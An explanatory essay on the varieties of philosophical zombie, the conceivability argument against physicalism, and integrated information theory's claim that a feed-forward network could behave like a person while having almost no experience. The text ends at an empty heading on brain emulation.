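# Zombies the laws of nature allow and zombies that are only conceivable

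## What kinds of zombie are there, and in what sense might each be possible?

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. It walks, talks and argues as people do, unlike the zombies of horror films. Philosophers use zombies to ask how experience depends on the physical world, and above all to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. They argue that if a physical copy of a person could lack experience in some possible world, then experience must be something beyond the physical. Few philosophers who make this argument believe that zombies could exist in our own world.

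Another kind of zombie comes from integrated information theory (IIT), a scientific theory of consciousness proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. IIT identifies experience with a certain kind of causal structure inside a physical system. It implies that a machine could, under the actual laws of nature, behave exactly as a person does and have almost no experience. The word "zombie" fits both this machine and the philosophers' zombie, but the two differ in how closely they resemble us and in the sense in which they are possible. IIT's zombie is therefore not just a bolder version of the philosophers' one.

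### What a zombie lacks

Philosophers use "experience" to mean what it is like, from the inside, to be in some state, such as smelling roasting coffee or having a headache. They often speak of qualia, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* explains roughly as the properties by which we classify experiences according to what they are like. The word doesn't imply anything non-physical, and physicalists use it too.

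Experience in this sense differs from being awake, paying attention or being able to report what one perceives. Chalmers (1995), in *The Conscious Mind*, illustrates the difference by imagining a twin identical to him molecule for molecule. Chalmers is looking out of a window at some trees, eating a chocolate bar, with a dull ache in his right shoulder. His twin stands at an identical window. The twin's brain processes the light from the trees, and he can describe them. He will say that the chocolate tastes good and that his shoulder hurts. He is awake and can focus his attention, so in one ordinary sense he is conscious. But he has no sensation of green, no taste of chocolate and no pain.

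### How closely the duplicate resembles us

Descartes believed that no machine could pass for a human being, because it could not use language creatively or act appropriately in arbitrarily varied situations. So he never had to ask whether a machine might pass and still have no mind. A *behavioural duplicate*, the kind of machine he thought impossible, gives the same outputs as a person for every input, whatever goes on inside it. The philosopher Ned Block's well-known example is a giant look-up table that stores a reply to everything anyone could say to it and does nothing but find the right entry.

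A *functional duplicate* also copies the person's internal organisation, part for part, at a stated level of detail. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives an exact account of what has to match. One specifies a number of components, a number of possible states for each, and the rules by which the states depend on one another. In symbols, if xᵢ(t) is the state of component i at time t and u(t) is the input, there is a rule fᵢ for each component:

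xᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(x₁(t), …, xₙ(t), u(t))

A further rule determines the outputs from the states of the components. Two systems are functional duplicates when their components and states can be paired so that all these rules match, and when the two systems are in corresponding states at the time. Without the second condition, a person's sleeping twin would count as a duplicate of the person awake. The material of the components does not matter. Silicon chips could replace neurons, and the people of China could in principle do the same, each acting as one neuron and signalling to the others by radio.

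The level of detail at which we describe a system's organisation matters, because almost anything shares some organisation with a brain. At a coarse enough level, a brain is two interacting hemispheres, and many simple gadgets also have two interacting parts. Chalmers therefore chooses a level fine enough to determine what the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

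The last kind is the *physical duplicate*, which shares every property that a completed physics would list. A *classic zombie* is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience. According to the encyclopedia's entry on zombies, some philosophers, following Bertrand Russell, suspect that physics describes only how things are disposed to affect one another and leaves out whatever intrinsic nature underlies those dispositions. If they are right, a copy that matched us in everything physics describes might still differ from us in its intrinsic nature. A physicalist who holds this view can allow that such a structural copy might lack experience and still deny that a full physical copy, which would share our intrinsic nature too, could lack it.

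A zombie of a stricter grade also meets the standards of the looser ones. A physical duplicate in the same surroundings and under the same physical laws has the same functional organisation at every level of detail, and a functional duplicate at Chalmers's chosen level behaves as the original does. A behavioural duplicate need not be a functional one, since the look-up table gives a person's answers but has none of the person's organisation. A functional duplicate need not be a physical one either, since a silicon brain has the same organisation but different chemistry.

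"Duplicate" is also a safer word than "zombie". *Zombie Intuitions*, an experimental study, found that people's intuitions about the philosophical thought experiment shifted depending on whether the text spoke of a "zombie" or a "duplicate". It attributes the shift to stereotypes that the word "zombie" calls up even when the context cancels them. The finding bears on whether people can really conceive of a classic zombie, but not on IIT's prediction, which rests on the theory rather than on what anyone can imagine.

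### How wide the possibility is

Something is *conceivable*, as the word is used here, if ideal reasoning alone cannot rule it out. Chalmers's example in *The Conscious Mind* is a mile-high unicycle, which nobody has made but whose description contains no contradiction. People can misjudge what is conceivable because their reasoning can fall short of the ideal. Someone might think she can conceive of Fermat's last theorem being false because she can picture famous mathematicians announcing a counterexample. But since the theorem is true, she has only pictured mathematicians making a mistake.

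Conceivability concerns what reasoning can settle, while *metaphysical possibility* concerns how the world could have been. Something is metaphysically possible if it is true in at least one possible world. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and its laws of nature may differ from ours. Philosophers widely take this to be the most inclusive kind of real possibility, as Clarke-Doane notes in *Metaphysical and Absolute Possibility*.

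Something can be conceivable without being metaphysically possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) illustrates this with gold, which has atomic number 79. Before anyone did the chemistry, no amount of reasoning could have ruled out gold with atomic number 78. Yet a substance with 78 protons in each nucleus would be platinum, and on the view that Saul Kripke made famous, there is no possible world in which gold has that number. Chalmers and Frank Jackson, however, hold that there is only one set of possible worlds, and that there appear to be two because a sentence can be used to describe them in two ways. The conceivability argument against physicalism depends on whether zombies are metaphysically possible or, like gold with atomic number 78, only conceivable.

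Something is *nomologically possible* (from the Greek *nomos*, law) if it is compatible with the actual laws of nature. Chalmers illustrates this with the law for one mole of an ideal gas, pV = KT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and K a constant. In our world, a mole of gas at a given temperature and volume can have only one pressure. In a world where K is larger, the same gas at the same temperature and volume has a higher pressure, which is metaphysically possible but nomologically impossible. A minority of philosophers, the necessitarians, think the laws could not have been different, so they deny that there are any such worlds. On their view, whatever the laws exclude is also metaphysically impossible. Most of the debate about zombies assumes the majority view, that the laws could have been different.

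The laws of nature can permit something that could never be built because the universe holds too little matter or will not last long enough. A thing is *buildable* if the laws permit it and the resources suffice. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation, a hundred-word conversation could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways. A look-up table needs an entry for each, but the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The laws don't limit the number of atoms, so this shortage alone does not make the table nomologically impossible. The distinction is not always clear, though, because no signal travels faster than light, and a table that size could not find its answers in time to keep up with a conversation. If replying promptly is part of the behaviour to be copied, the table may be nomologically impossible after all. The people of China would also be too few to play one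 neuron each, though by a much smaller margin, since a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, or some seventy for every inhabitant.

Something can be buildable in this sense even if nobody could build it next year. For example, no airliner flies from London to New York in under an hour, but that is a limit of current technology. Neither the laws of nature nor the supply of matter rules out such a flight.

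In *Modal Science*, Williamson classes metaphysical, physical and immediate practical possibility as types of *objective* possibility. He contrasts them with epistemic possibility, which depends on what someone knows or could work out. Conceivability belongs on the epistemic side, so inferring that something is metaphysically possible because it is conceivable moves from what reasoning can reach to how things could have been, and that step needs an argument. Moving among the three objective types only widens or narrows one range of situations.

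### The grid

The table below combines each grade of duplicate with each sense of possibility, giving twelve different claims that someone might mean by "zombies are possible". Each cell describes a creature with no experience, or almost none, that would make the claim true. Some of these examples depend on a disputed assumption about experience, and including them does not mean that the claim is correct.

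| Duplicate | Conceivable | Metaphysically possible | Nomologically possible | Buildable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A look-up table with a reply to every remark | A hollow body that moves and speaks like a person because its world has different laws of motion | A network with a person's inputs and outputs in which signals run only one way, if IIT is true | A network of that kind small enough for the matter and time available, if IIT is true |
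| Functional | The people of China, each doing the job of one neuron | A silicon brain in a world whose laws tie experience to living cells | Water-pipes organised like a brain, if experience requires the brain's biochemistry | A computer running an emulation of a brain, on the same assumption |
| Physical | Chalmers's twin at the window | A whole world physically like ours, with no experience anywhere in it | A particle-for-particle copy of a living person, in our world, that feels nothing | The same copy, assembled in a laboratory |

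Philosophers imagined a world without experience before they called its inhabitants zombies. G. F. Stout described such a world in 1931 to attack epiphenomenalism, the view that experience is a by-product with no effects on the physical world. If that view were true, he wrote, human bodies would have gone on building bridges, speaking in Parliament and arguing about materialism even if nobody had ever experienced anything. Stout found this incredible. Keith Campbell wrote of an "imitation man" in 1970, and Robert Kirk established the term "zombie" in philosophy in 1974.

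An emulation, a computer program that reproduces a brain's activity neuron by neuron, belongs in the middle row only if the simulated neurons count as the system's components. The computer is then a functional duplicate of the brain. If only pieces of hardware count, the computer's organisation is nothing like a brain's, and the computer belongs in the row above. Under IIT, whether a computer is conscious depends on its hardware, so the same choice comes up whenever someone asks whether an emulated person would be conscious.

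### Which claims follow from which

For any given creature, the entailments run from right to left across the three objective columns. Whatever is buildable is nomologically possible, by definition. Whatever is nomologically possible is metaphysically possible, since a world with our laws is one of the ways things could have been. Neither entailment holds in reverse, because the look-up table is nomologically possible but not buildable, and the gas at the wrong pressure is metaphysically possible but not nomologically possible.

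If one kind of zombie is possible in any objective sense, the kinds in the rows above it are also possible in that sense. A physical duplicate without experience, for example, is itself both a functional and a behavioural duplicate without experience. The inference does not work down the rows. Even if a look-up table would have no experience, that is no reason to think that a copy of someone's brain would have none.

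The classic claim is that a *physical* duplicate without experience is *metaphysically* possible. IIT predicts that a *behavioural* duplicate with almost no experience is *nomologically* possible. Neither claim implies the other, because the classic claim doesn't imply that any zombie is nomologically possible, and IIT's prediction doesn't imply that a physical duplicate could lack experience. Only a weaker claim follows from both, that a behavioural duplicate with little or no experience is metaphysically possible. Counting an emulation as a functional duplicate would move IIT's zombie down a row in the table, but IIT's prediction still wouldn't imply the classic claim, since the emulation would differ physically from us.

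The positions people take show this independence. Someone who accepts IIT should reject the classic zombie, because a physical copy of a person has the same causal structure as the person, and according to IIT that structure *is* the experience. Chalmers takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that the classic zombie is metaphysically possible, but on his web page *zombies on the web* he denies that functional zombies could actually exist. He relies on a principle he calls organisational invariance, according to which, given our laws, systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience. The principle doesn't cover systems that match us only in behaviour, so Chalmers could agree with IIT about the look-up table, but not about an emulated brain, at least if its simulated neurons count as components.

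### What dualists and physicalists usually accept

Almost no one defends the two right-hand cells of the bottom row. Dualists hold that experience is something beyond the physical facts, but most of them think that laws of nature connect the two, so that in our world the right physical state reliably brings experience with it. Chalmers is a dualist of this kind, and in *The Conscious Mind* he says that any replica of him would probably be conscious. Physicalists go further and hold that a replica would be conscious in every possible world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on zombies points out, physicalists cannot answer the zombie argument merely by appealing to the laws of nature, because these dualists already agree that the laws exclude zombies.

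Physicalism is the view that there is nothing over and above the physical. If it is true, then in Kripke's image, God would have had no work left to do to create minds after fixing all the physical facts. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on a system's functional organisation, meaning how its inputs, inner states and outputs cause one another, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a functional duplicate of a conscious person would also be conscious.

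People often hold the two views together, but neither implies the other, and they can give different answers about the middle row. According to the same entry, many physicalists accept that merely behavioural or functional duplicates of us might lack qualia. Suppose that pain is a certain state of living nerve cells. A silicon brain has no such cells, so it feels no pain, however exactly its chips copy what the cells do. For a physicalist who thinks this, it is true in our world as in any other, so the silicon brain would be a *lawful zombie*, a behavioural or functional duplicate without experience that the actual laws allow. Such a zombie is compatible with physicalism because it differs from us physically as well as in lacking pain.

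Functionalists must deny that a silicon functional duplicate of a conscious being could be a zombie, in our world or any other. Organisational invariance is weaker than functionalism. As Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, it is consistent with nomologically impossible worlds in which functional duplicates differ in their experience, or in whether they have any, because of what they are made of. Chalmers can therefore accept that silicon zombies are possible under other laws of nature, but he has to deny, against IIT and some physicalists, that anyone could make one in our world.

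## What do the classic zombie arguments claim about our world?

Stout had presented his world without experience as an absurdity, but by the 1970s philosophers were treating such a world as a serious possibility and using it against physicalism. Campbell used his imitation man to argue against the identity theory, the view that mental states are brain states. If a being could have brain states exactly like ours and feel no pain, then pain can't be a brain state. In his 1974 paper "Zombies versus Materialists", Kirk argued more broadly that physicalists must hold that the physical truths entail the mental truths, so if even one zombie is possible, physicalism is false. He also tried to show that zombies are possible, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on zombies, his arguments rested on much the same intuitions as the zombie idea itself. Kirk later changed his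 mind and argued that zombies are not even conceivable.

### The conceivability argument

Chalmers gave the argument its best-known form in *The Conscious Mind* and stated it more precisely in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002). Let P be the conjunction of all microphysical truths about the universe, and let Q be any truth about experience, such as the truth that someone has a headache.

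1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If that is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so physicalists have to reject one of them. Few deny that the possibility of a zombie world would refute physicalism, since physicalism holds that the physical facts fix all the others. Stephan Leuenberger is an exception. He suggests physicalists can allow that, in some world physically identical to ours, a non-physical "blocker" might stop the physical facts from producing experience. But if someone's pain *is* a state of her brain, nothing could block the pain and leave the brain state in place. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether zombies are conceivable and whether their being conceivable would make them possible.

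### Can anyone really conceive of a zombie?

Chalmers at first called it obvious that zombies are conceivable, since he could find no contradiction in the description. He recognised that this was not enough and added arguments. In one, tiny people with phones take over the work of someone's neurons, much as the people of China might. Chalmers needs only the claim that we can't settle whether this system has experience by reasoning from its description. He doesn't need to show, against the functionalists, that it has none. If the neurons are then put back, it is hard to see why the change of material should let us settle the question by reasoning alone.

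In another argument, Frank Jackson imagines Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, it seems she will learn what seeing red is like. If so, she could not have worked this out from the physical facts, even with perfect reasoning.

Chalmers also gives a general reason why no amount of extra physics would explain consciousness. Physicists describe how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes over time, and from that we can deduce only more facts about arrangement and change. Such facts are enough to explain the weather, or life, since being alive is a matter of growing, reproducing and so on. They can explain pain only if pain is also just a matter of what a system does.

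The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that people who believe they can conceive of zombies "invariably underestimate the task" and end up imagining something that breaks their own definition. He thinks consciousness is a huge complex of informational capacities, such as noticing, comparing, remembering and reporting. A zombie has all of these by definition. Someone who pictures a zombie pictures the capacities continuing without consciousness, but on Dennett's view consciousness is nothing beyond the capacities. He compares people who think zombies are conceivable to an imaginary vitalist who insists that life itself remains a mystery after biologists have explained metabolism, growth and reproduction.

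Chalmers replies that real vitalists doubted that physical processes could explain growth and reproduction, but generally agreed that these were the things to explain. C. D. Broad, a vitalist, thought that "being alive" just means behaving in certain ways, but denied that the same was true of consciousness. Experience seems to be something further to explain, which each of us knows from our own case. Chalmers thinks a full account of why people *say* they are conscious might remove an outside observer's reason to believe in experience, but not the reason each of us has from our own case. He admits that his dispute with Dennett usually comes down to intuition. Most people share Chalmers's intuition, which puts the burden on Dennett but does not show that he is wrong.

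A more cautious objection is that the zombie world may contain a contradiction that is hard to find. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Zombies! Zombies?*, compares the zombie world to the claim that all odd numbers are prime, which looks true if you check only 3, 5 and 7. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends epiphenomenalism, answered in the comments that Yudkowsky had shown only that the zombie world is strange, and had not identified any contradiction. Daniel Stoljar argues that if we don't yet know all the relevant physical facts, we haven't conceived of a being that shares them with us. His objection is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require denying that experience needs explaining. Chalmers answers that new physics would still describe only arrangement and change, unless it also described the intrinsic nature of matter.

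### From conceivable to possible

Many physicalists concede that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, and compare them to gold with atomic number 78. Their usual example is water, which is H₂O in every possible world, though no one could discover this just by reasoning about the concept of water. Perhaps scientists will discover in the same way that pain is a certain brain state.

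Chalmers answers that when we conceive that water is not H₂O, we imagine a world whose seas and rivers contain some other clear, drinkable liquid, which philosophers call XYZ. If that world turned out to be the actual one, we would rightly conclude that water is XYZ. But since our water is H₂O, we should describe the other world as having a watery liquid but no water. The world we imagined is possible, and our only mistake was to describe it as one where water is not H₂O.

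Chalmers then applies the same reasoning to zombies. If every conceivable situation corresponds to some possible world, even one we may be misdescribing, then there is a possible world that seems to match ours physically and to lack experience. A physicalist has to show where this description is wrong. Chalmers argues that the part about experience can't be wrong, because anything that feels like pain is pain, whereas a liquid can seem like water without being water. The part about physics could be wrong if the things that behave like our electrons in that world have a different intrinsic nature, as Russell's followers allow. But if that difference is what removes experience, then experience in our world must depend on the intrinsic nature of matter, which physics doesn't describe. This view is Russellian monism, which Chalmers calls type-F monism, and few physicalists had it in mind. He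 concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

The remaining physicalist option is to say that experience is a special case, in which something conceivable corresponds to no possible world. Chalmers objects that nobody has an independent reason to believe in such cases, and that physicalists postulate them to save their theory. The best physicalist answer is to explain why experience is special. According to *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, proponents of the strategy hold that our concepts of our own experiences have no *a priori* connections to any other concepts. That would put the gap in our concepts rather than in the world, and explain why we can't reason from brain states to pain even if the two are the same thing.

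Chalmers asks whether a zombie would have the psychological feature that is supposed to produce this isolation. If a zombie would have it, the feature can't explain how our situation differs from a zombie's. If we can conceive of a zombie without it, then physical facts don't explain the feature either. A physicalist can reply to the second result that this gap, too, is only in our concepts. That reply is consistent, but it gives a neutral party little reason to accept the identity.

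Keith Frankish challenges the step from conceivable to possible in another way. He asks us to consider an *anti-zombie*, a physical duplicate of one of us whose physical properties alone make it conscious. Anti-zombies seem conceivable, so if whatever is conceivable is possible, they are possible too. But zombies and anti-zombies can't both be possible, because they have the same physical properties, and if those properties are enough to make one conscious, they are enough to make the other conscious. Chalmers's most promising reply is to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable. Yet to most people who consider them, neither physicalism nor the zombie world looks contradictory. If ideal reasoning rules out one of the two, as Chalmers must hold, then our ordinary sense of what is conceivable is wrong about at least one of them.

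### The laws of our world

Chalmers accepts the argument but still expects no zombies in our world, because he thinks laws of nature tie experience to the physical. He derives this view from four premises in a section of *The Conscious Mind* headed *The Logical Geography of the Issues*. The premises are that experience exists, that the physical facts don't logically guarantee it, that physicalism is false if there is anything the physical facts don't logically guarantee, and that the physical world is *causally closed*, meaning no physical event needs a non-physical cause. He also assumes that physically identical beings will have identical experiences, and concludes that experience arises from the physical by natural law, which he calls *natural supervenience*.

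On this view, the zombie world has the same physical laws as ours, and its atoms move in the same way. It lacks the *psychophysical* laws that connect physical states with experiences in our world. Because of those laws, Chalmers expects an actual replica of himself to be conscious. But the conceivability argument doesn't support the assumption that physically identical beings in our world have the same experiences. Chalmers makes that assumption separately because it is plausible, and many of his opponents accept it.

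Anyone who accepts that zombies are possible must therefore reject physicalism, or at least adopt Russellian monism, which some philosophers classify as physicalism and others do not. They must also add psychophysical laws to the list of basic laws. Chalmers expects these to be as fundamental as the laws of relativity or quantum mechanics, with nothing deeper to explain them. He argues that physicalists who grant that zombies are conceivable must accept something equally unexplained, the identity of pain with a brain state. We can deduce that water is H₂O from a complete physical description of the world, but on their own account we can't deduce that a brain state is pain. Dennett can keep physicalism without unexplained laws or identities, if one can believe his account of experience.

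### Does experience do anything?

The third problem is the one that troubled Stout. If everything physical, including every word that anyone says about experience, can happen without experience, then experience seems to make no difference to physical events in our world either. In *Interactionist Zombies*, Khawaja sets out an argument for this that he finds in the philosophers John Perry and Andrew Bailey. Its first premise is that if our world has a zombie duplicate, the physical events in our world would have happened even without any experience. Its second is that one thing causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. The argument concludes that experience causes nothing physical.

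Yudkowsky illustrates this by tracing the causes of a single act. A philosopher types that zombies are possible. Her fingers move because muscles contract, the muscles contract because of signals from the motor cortex, and those signals come from whatever in the brain produces her inner speech about consciousness. Her zombie twin types the same sentence because of the same physical causes. Chalmers accepts this about his own twin, who writes chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness, and calls it "at once delightful and disturbing". Yudkowsky concludes that the epiphenomenalist must believe in an experience that has no effects, a separate physical explanation of why people talk about it, and psychophysical laws that happen to make their talk true. Each unexplained assumption makes a theory less probable, and he thinks that physicalism and Descartes's dualism, in which the mind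 moves the body, both need fewer.

In defence of epiphenomenalism, Chalmers points out that we would believe pain moves the hand away from the flame even if the brain caused both, because the movement regularly follows the pain. Evolution does not refute the view either. If natural selection favours certain brains and the laws of nature attach experience to such brains, experience comes along as a by-product. He suggests that we could know about an experience that has no effects because the experience is part of our belief about it. Someone's belief that she is seeing red partly consists of the red experience, so nothing has to carry information from the experience to the belief. Her zombie twin makes the same sounds but has a different belief.

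Kirk doubts that this is enough. We attend to our experiences, compare them and remember them, all of which involves one change causing another. An experience that causes nothing could play no part in this, so it is hard to see how we could be in touch with it. Chalmers calls epiphenomenalism coherent but inelegant, and grants that it makes the match between our experiences and our reports look like a coincidence.

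In a comment on *Zombies! Zombies?*, Chalmers answered that he accepts the possibility of zombies but not epiphenomenalism. He wrote that the argument leaves a choice between epiphenomenalism, interactionism and Russellian monism. Interactionists hold that experience affects the physical world, so they deny that the physical world is causally closed. Chalmers thinks that quantum mechanics leaves room for this. In the standard formulation, the state of a system normally evolves by a deterministic equation but changes abruptly when someone measures it, and physicists have no agreed definition of a measurement. Conscious observation might trigger the change. Other interpretations give the observer no such role, and Chalmers is not especially inclined to endorse interactionism. Russellian monists can accept that the physical world is causally closed, because they hold that experience, or something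 that makes it up, is the inner nature of the matter that does the causing. But it is hard to explain how the inner natures of countless particles could combine into one person's unified experience.

Yudkowsky argued that if experience helps to make neurons fire, removing it removes a cause, so the neurons of the zombie world fire for no reason. Chalmers has suggested that an interactionist should picture the zombie world in just this way, with the same events but some gaps in their causes. Khawaja objects that if physical laws determine everything that happens in the zombie world, there are no gaps, and experience is redundant in ours. If they don't, it is doubtful that the same physical laws hold in both worlds. The interactionist could reply that a zombie world need only match ours in its physical properties, not its physical laws, but that is a weaker kind of duplicate than most people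 imagine.

Khawaja's own solution is to concede that our world has no zombie duplicate. Sometimes an event has two causes, each sufficient alone, as when two hunters' bullets pierce a deer's heart at the same instant. He suggests that in some very remote possible world, all the effects of experience might also have a sufficient physical cause. That world could have a zombie duplicate, and one pair of physically identical worlds that differ in experience is enough to refute physicalism. If this works, the possibility of zombies does not imply that our experience has no effects.

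### Which systems have experience

The psychophysical laws of our world might attach experience to any material organised like a brain, only to living nerve cells, or to every particle of matter. In each case one can imagine keeping the physics and removing the psychophysical laws, and the result is the same zombie world. The conceivability argument is therefore equally good or bad whichever laws we have, and accepting it does not help us decide whether a crab or a computer feels anything. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance would settle whether a silicon brain has experience, but he supports it with a separate argument about replacing neurons one by one.

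If experience has no physical effects, we also cannot be certain that other people have it, because nothing they say or do, and nothing in their brains, could prove it. Some philosophers count this as a reason to reject zombies. Campbell instead concluded that we really are ignorant of other minds.

Interactionists could in principle test for experience, because an experience that affects matter might leave a trace. Chalmers notes that different hypotheses about when quantum states collapse lead to different predictions, though the differences are extremely small and nobody could measure them when he wrote. If experiments one day showed that collapse happens where there is a conscious observer, physicists would have an empirical test for the presence of experience.

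## What does integrated information theory predict about duplicates of us?

IIT is meant to determine whether each physical system in our world has experience, a question the conceivability argument leaves open. Tononi proposed the theory in 2004 and has revised it several times since. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version.

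### From experience to cause and effect

Many neuroscientists who study consciousness look for the brain activity that accompanies experience. Tononi instead lists the properties that every experience must have, then works out what a physical system would need to be like to account for them. He starts from the fact that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having an experience of doubting. The theory adds five more properties, called *axioms*, and pairs each with a requirement on physical systems, called a *postulate*.

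| Property | What it means for an experience | What it requires of a physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for whoever has it, not for an onlooker | The system must affect itself and be affected by itself |
| Information | It is this particular experience and no other | The system's present state must pick out a particular cause and a particular effect |
| Integration | It is one whole | The system must do this as a whole, in a way that separate parts could not |
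| Exclusion | It has definite limits: you see the room in front of you, not just its left half, and not the wall behind your head as well | One definite set of elements must do it, at one definite level of detail |
| Composition | It has a structure: a body on a bed, in a room | Subsets of the elements must have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

Integration is the part of the theory that matters most for duplicates. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, illustrate it with the word HONEYMOON in the middle of a blank page. Someone who reads it has a single experience of the whole word, rather than one experience of HONEY on the left and another of MOON on the right.

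Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to postulates an inference to a good explanation, so it is not a proof. Someone could agree that every experience is unified and still doubt that it has to come from a physically unified system. The axioms can also be questioned. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, remark that one of them, exclusion, is not obvious from introspection, although they find it reasonable.

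In IIT, to exist physically is to have *cause-effect power*, the ability both to affect things and to be affected. To measure it, one would put a system into each of its possible states and record how likely each next state is. Every calculation in the theory starts from the resulting table, the *transition probability matrix*. This table contains much the same information as Chalmers's rules for a functional duplicate, so IIT and organisational invariance agree more than one might expect about what matters for consciousness. They disagree mainly about which things count as the components.

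### How the measure works

Take a set of elements, each of which is either on or off, and treat everything outside the set as a fixed background. The set's present state makes some next states more likely than others. For each possible next state, IIT measures this influence as

p(next | now) × log₂ [p(next | now) / p(next)]

Here p(next | now) is the probability that the present state leads to that next state, and p(next) is the average of this probability over all the states the set could be in now, weighted equally. The logarithm is positive when the present state makes the next state more likely than this average. Multiplying by p(next | now) lowers the score when the influence spreads over many outcomes. The score is measured in *ibits*, short for intrinsic bits. The next state with the highest score is the set's effect state, and a similar formula applied to previous states finds its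 cause state.

The calculation then tests whether the set does this as a whole. One divides the set into parts and cuts connections between them by replacing the signals with random noise. If p is the probability of the effect state before the cut and p_cut its probability afterwards, the loss is

φ = p × log₂ (p / p_cut)

We calculate the same kind of loss for the cause state and keep the smaller of the two losses. We repeat this for every way of cutting the set, including cuts that sever connections in only one direction. To compare large and small cuts fairly, we divide each loss by the number of connections the cut could affect, then find the cut with the smallest result. The system's integrated information, φs, is the loss from that cut before dividing by the number of connections. If any cut causes no loss, φs is zero, however strongly the system's parts interact elsewhere.

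Many overlapping sets can have a φs above zero, but only the one with the highest value is a *complex*, and according to IIT, only a complex is conscious. In an example with three elements, Albantakis and colleagues found a φs of 0.17 for two of them, 0.13 for all three and 0.06 for one element of the pair alone. The pair is therefore a complex. The third element is part of the background, even though it interacts with the other two.

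The same comparison determines the *grain*, or level of detail. The elements of a brain might be molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, and each time step might last a microsecond or a second. The relevant grain is the one that gives the highest φs.

After finding a complex, one examines every subset of its elements. A subset that has a cause and an effect within the complex, and that does not reduce to its parts, contributes a *distinction*. *Relations* bind together distinctions whose causes or effects overlap. According to IIT, an experience is identical to the whole structure of distinctions and relations, and the form of that structure determines what the experience is like. Each distinction and each relation has a value of integrated information, and the sum of these values, Φ, measures how much experience there is. In the version that Tononi and Koch used in 2014, Φ determined both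 where there was a complex and how conscious it was.

The theory's proponents use it to explain why some parts of the brain matter for experience and others do not. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it to a stroke become clumsy and slur their speech without complaining of any loss of consciousness. Tononi and Koch point out that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, whereas the cerebral cortex has specialised parts that interact strongly.

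According to integrated information theory (IIT), a neuron that is not firing still contributes to experience, because it would have affected other neurons differently if it had fired. If a drug disables that neuron, it contributes nothing, even though it was already silent. So if IIT is right, two brains could have exactly the same activity at a given moment but different experiences.

### Why a one-way connection counts for nothing

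Suppose a system has only two elements, A and B, and both are on. At each step B copies A's previous state, while A turns on or off with equal probability. Since A is on now, B will certainly be on next, and A has an even chance of being on. The probability that both will be on next is therefore 1/2, compared with 1/4 by chance. The first formula gives 1/2 × log₂ 2, or half an ibit, so the system has some influence over its own future.

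If we cut the connection from A to B, B receives noise, the probability that both will be on next falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the loss is half an ibit. If we cut from B to A instead, the probability stays at 1/2, because B never sent A a signal, and the loss is 1/2 × log₂ 1, which is zero. Since φs is the loss at the weakest point, φs is zero. Under IIT, A and B are not a single system, because B makes no difference to A.

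If A also copies B and both are on, the probability that both will be on next is 1. Cutting either connection lowers it to 1/2 and loses one ibit, while cutting both lowers it to 1/4 and loses two. The loss divided by the number of connections cut is one ibit in every case, and the theory's rule for such ties selects the cut with the largest undivided loss. The pair's φs is therefore two ibits, and the return connection has turned two separate elements into a complex.

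The same reasoning covers feed-forward networks of any size, in which signals run one way and never return to an earlier element. In any set of two or more elements, at least one receives nothing from the others, so cutting its inputs from them loses nothing. A single element also has a φs of zero, because it does not act on itself. Hence no set of elements in the network has a φs above zero. The arrangement of the connections is enough to show this, without calculating any probabilities.

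### A duplicate in which signals run one way

Mathematicians have shown that, for computations that finish within a fixed time, a feed-forward network can approximate the input-output behavior of any network with feedback, though it generally needs many more elements. Tononi and Koch conclude that a feed-forward network could in principle behave as a human brain does over such a period. They call this network a "perfect" zombie because it would pass for a person and, if IIT is right, have no experience, which would make it a lawful zombie.

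In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) constructed a network with feedback and a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over at least four steps. Under the version of IIT they used, only the network with feedback has a Φ above zero. So under IIT, behaviour does not determine experience, which raises the problem of how any experiment could confirm the difference between the two networks.

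The zero score can be proved from IIT's postulates, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a postulate, most likely the requirement that every part of a conscious system both affect the rest and be affected by it. Albantakis and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that, from the system's own perspective, elements that cannot do both are not part of it. A functionalist can reply that this sensibly explains what makes something one system, but does not obviously explain what makes it conscious.

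If IIT's zombie is a real machine, however, it has almost no experience rather than none. According to Barrett and colleagues, IIT implies that every piece of matter belongs to some complex, though mostly to tiny ones with almost no content, which IIT's proponents call "ontological dust". The wires and transistors of a feed-forward machine would contain such dust, as a stone does, but the dust would not add up to a mind that has the thoughts the machine seems to express.

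By contrast, a single light sensor connected to a one-bit memory forms a loop, and Tononi and Koch accept that it has a trace of experience. It would be conscious only of the distinction between "this" and "not this". So the sensor and its memory would have more experience than a feed-forward network that could hold a conversation.

### A computer that emulates a brain

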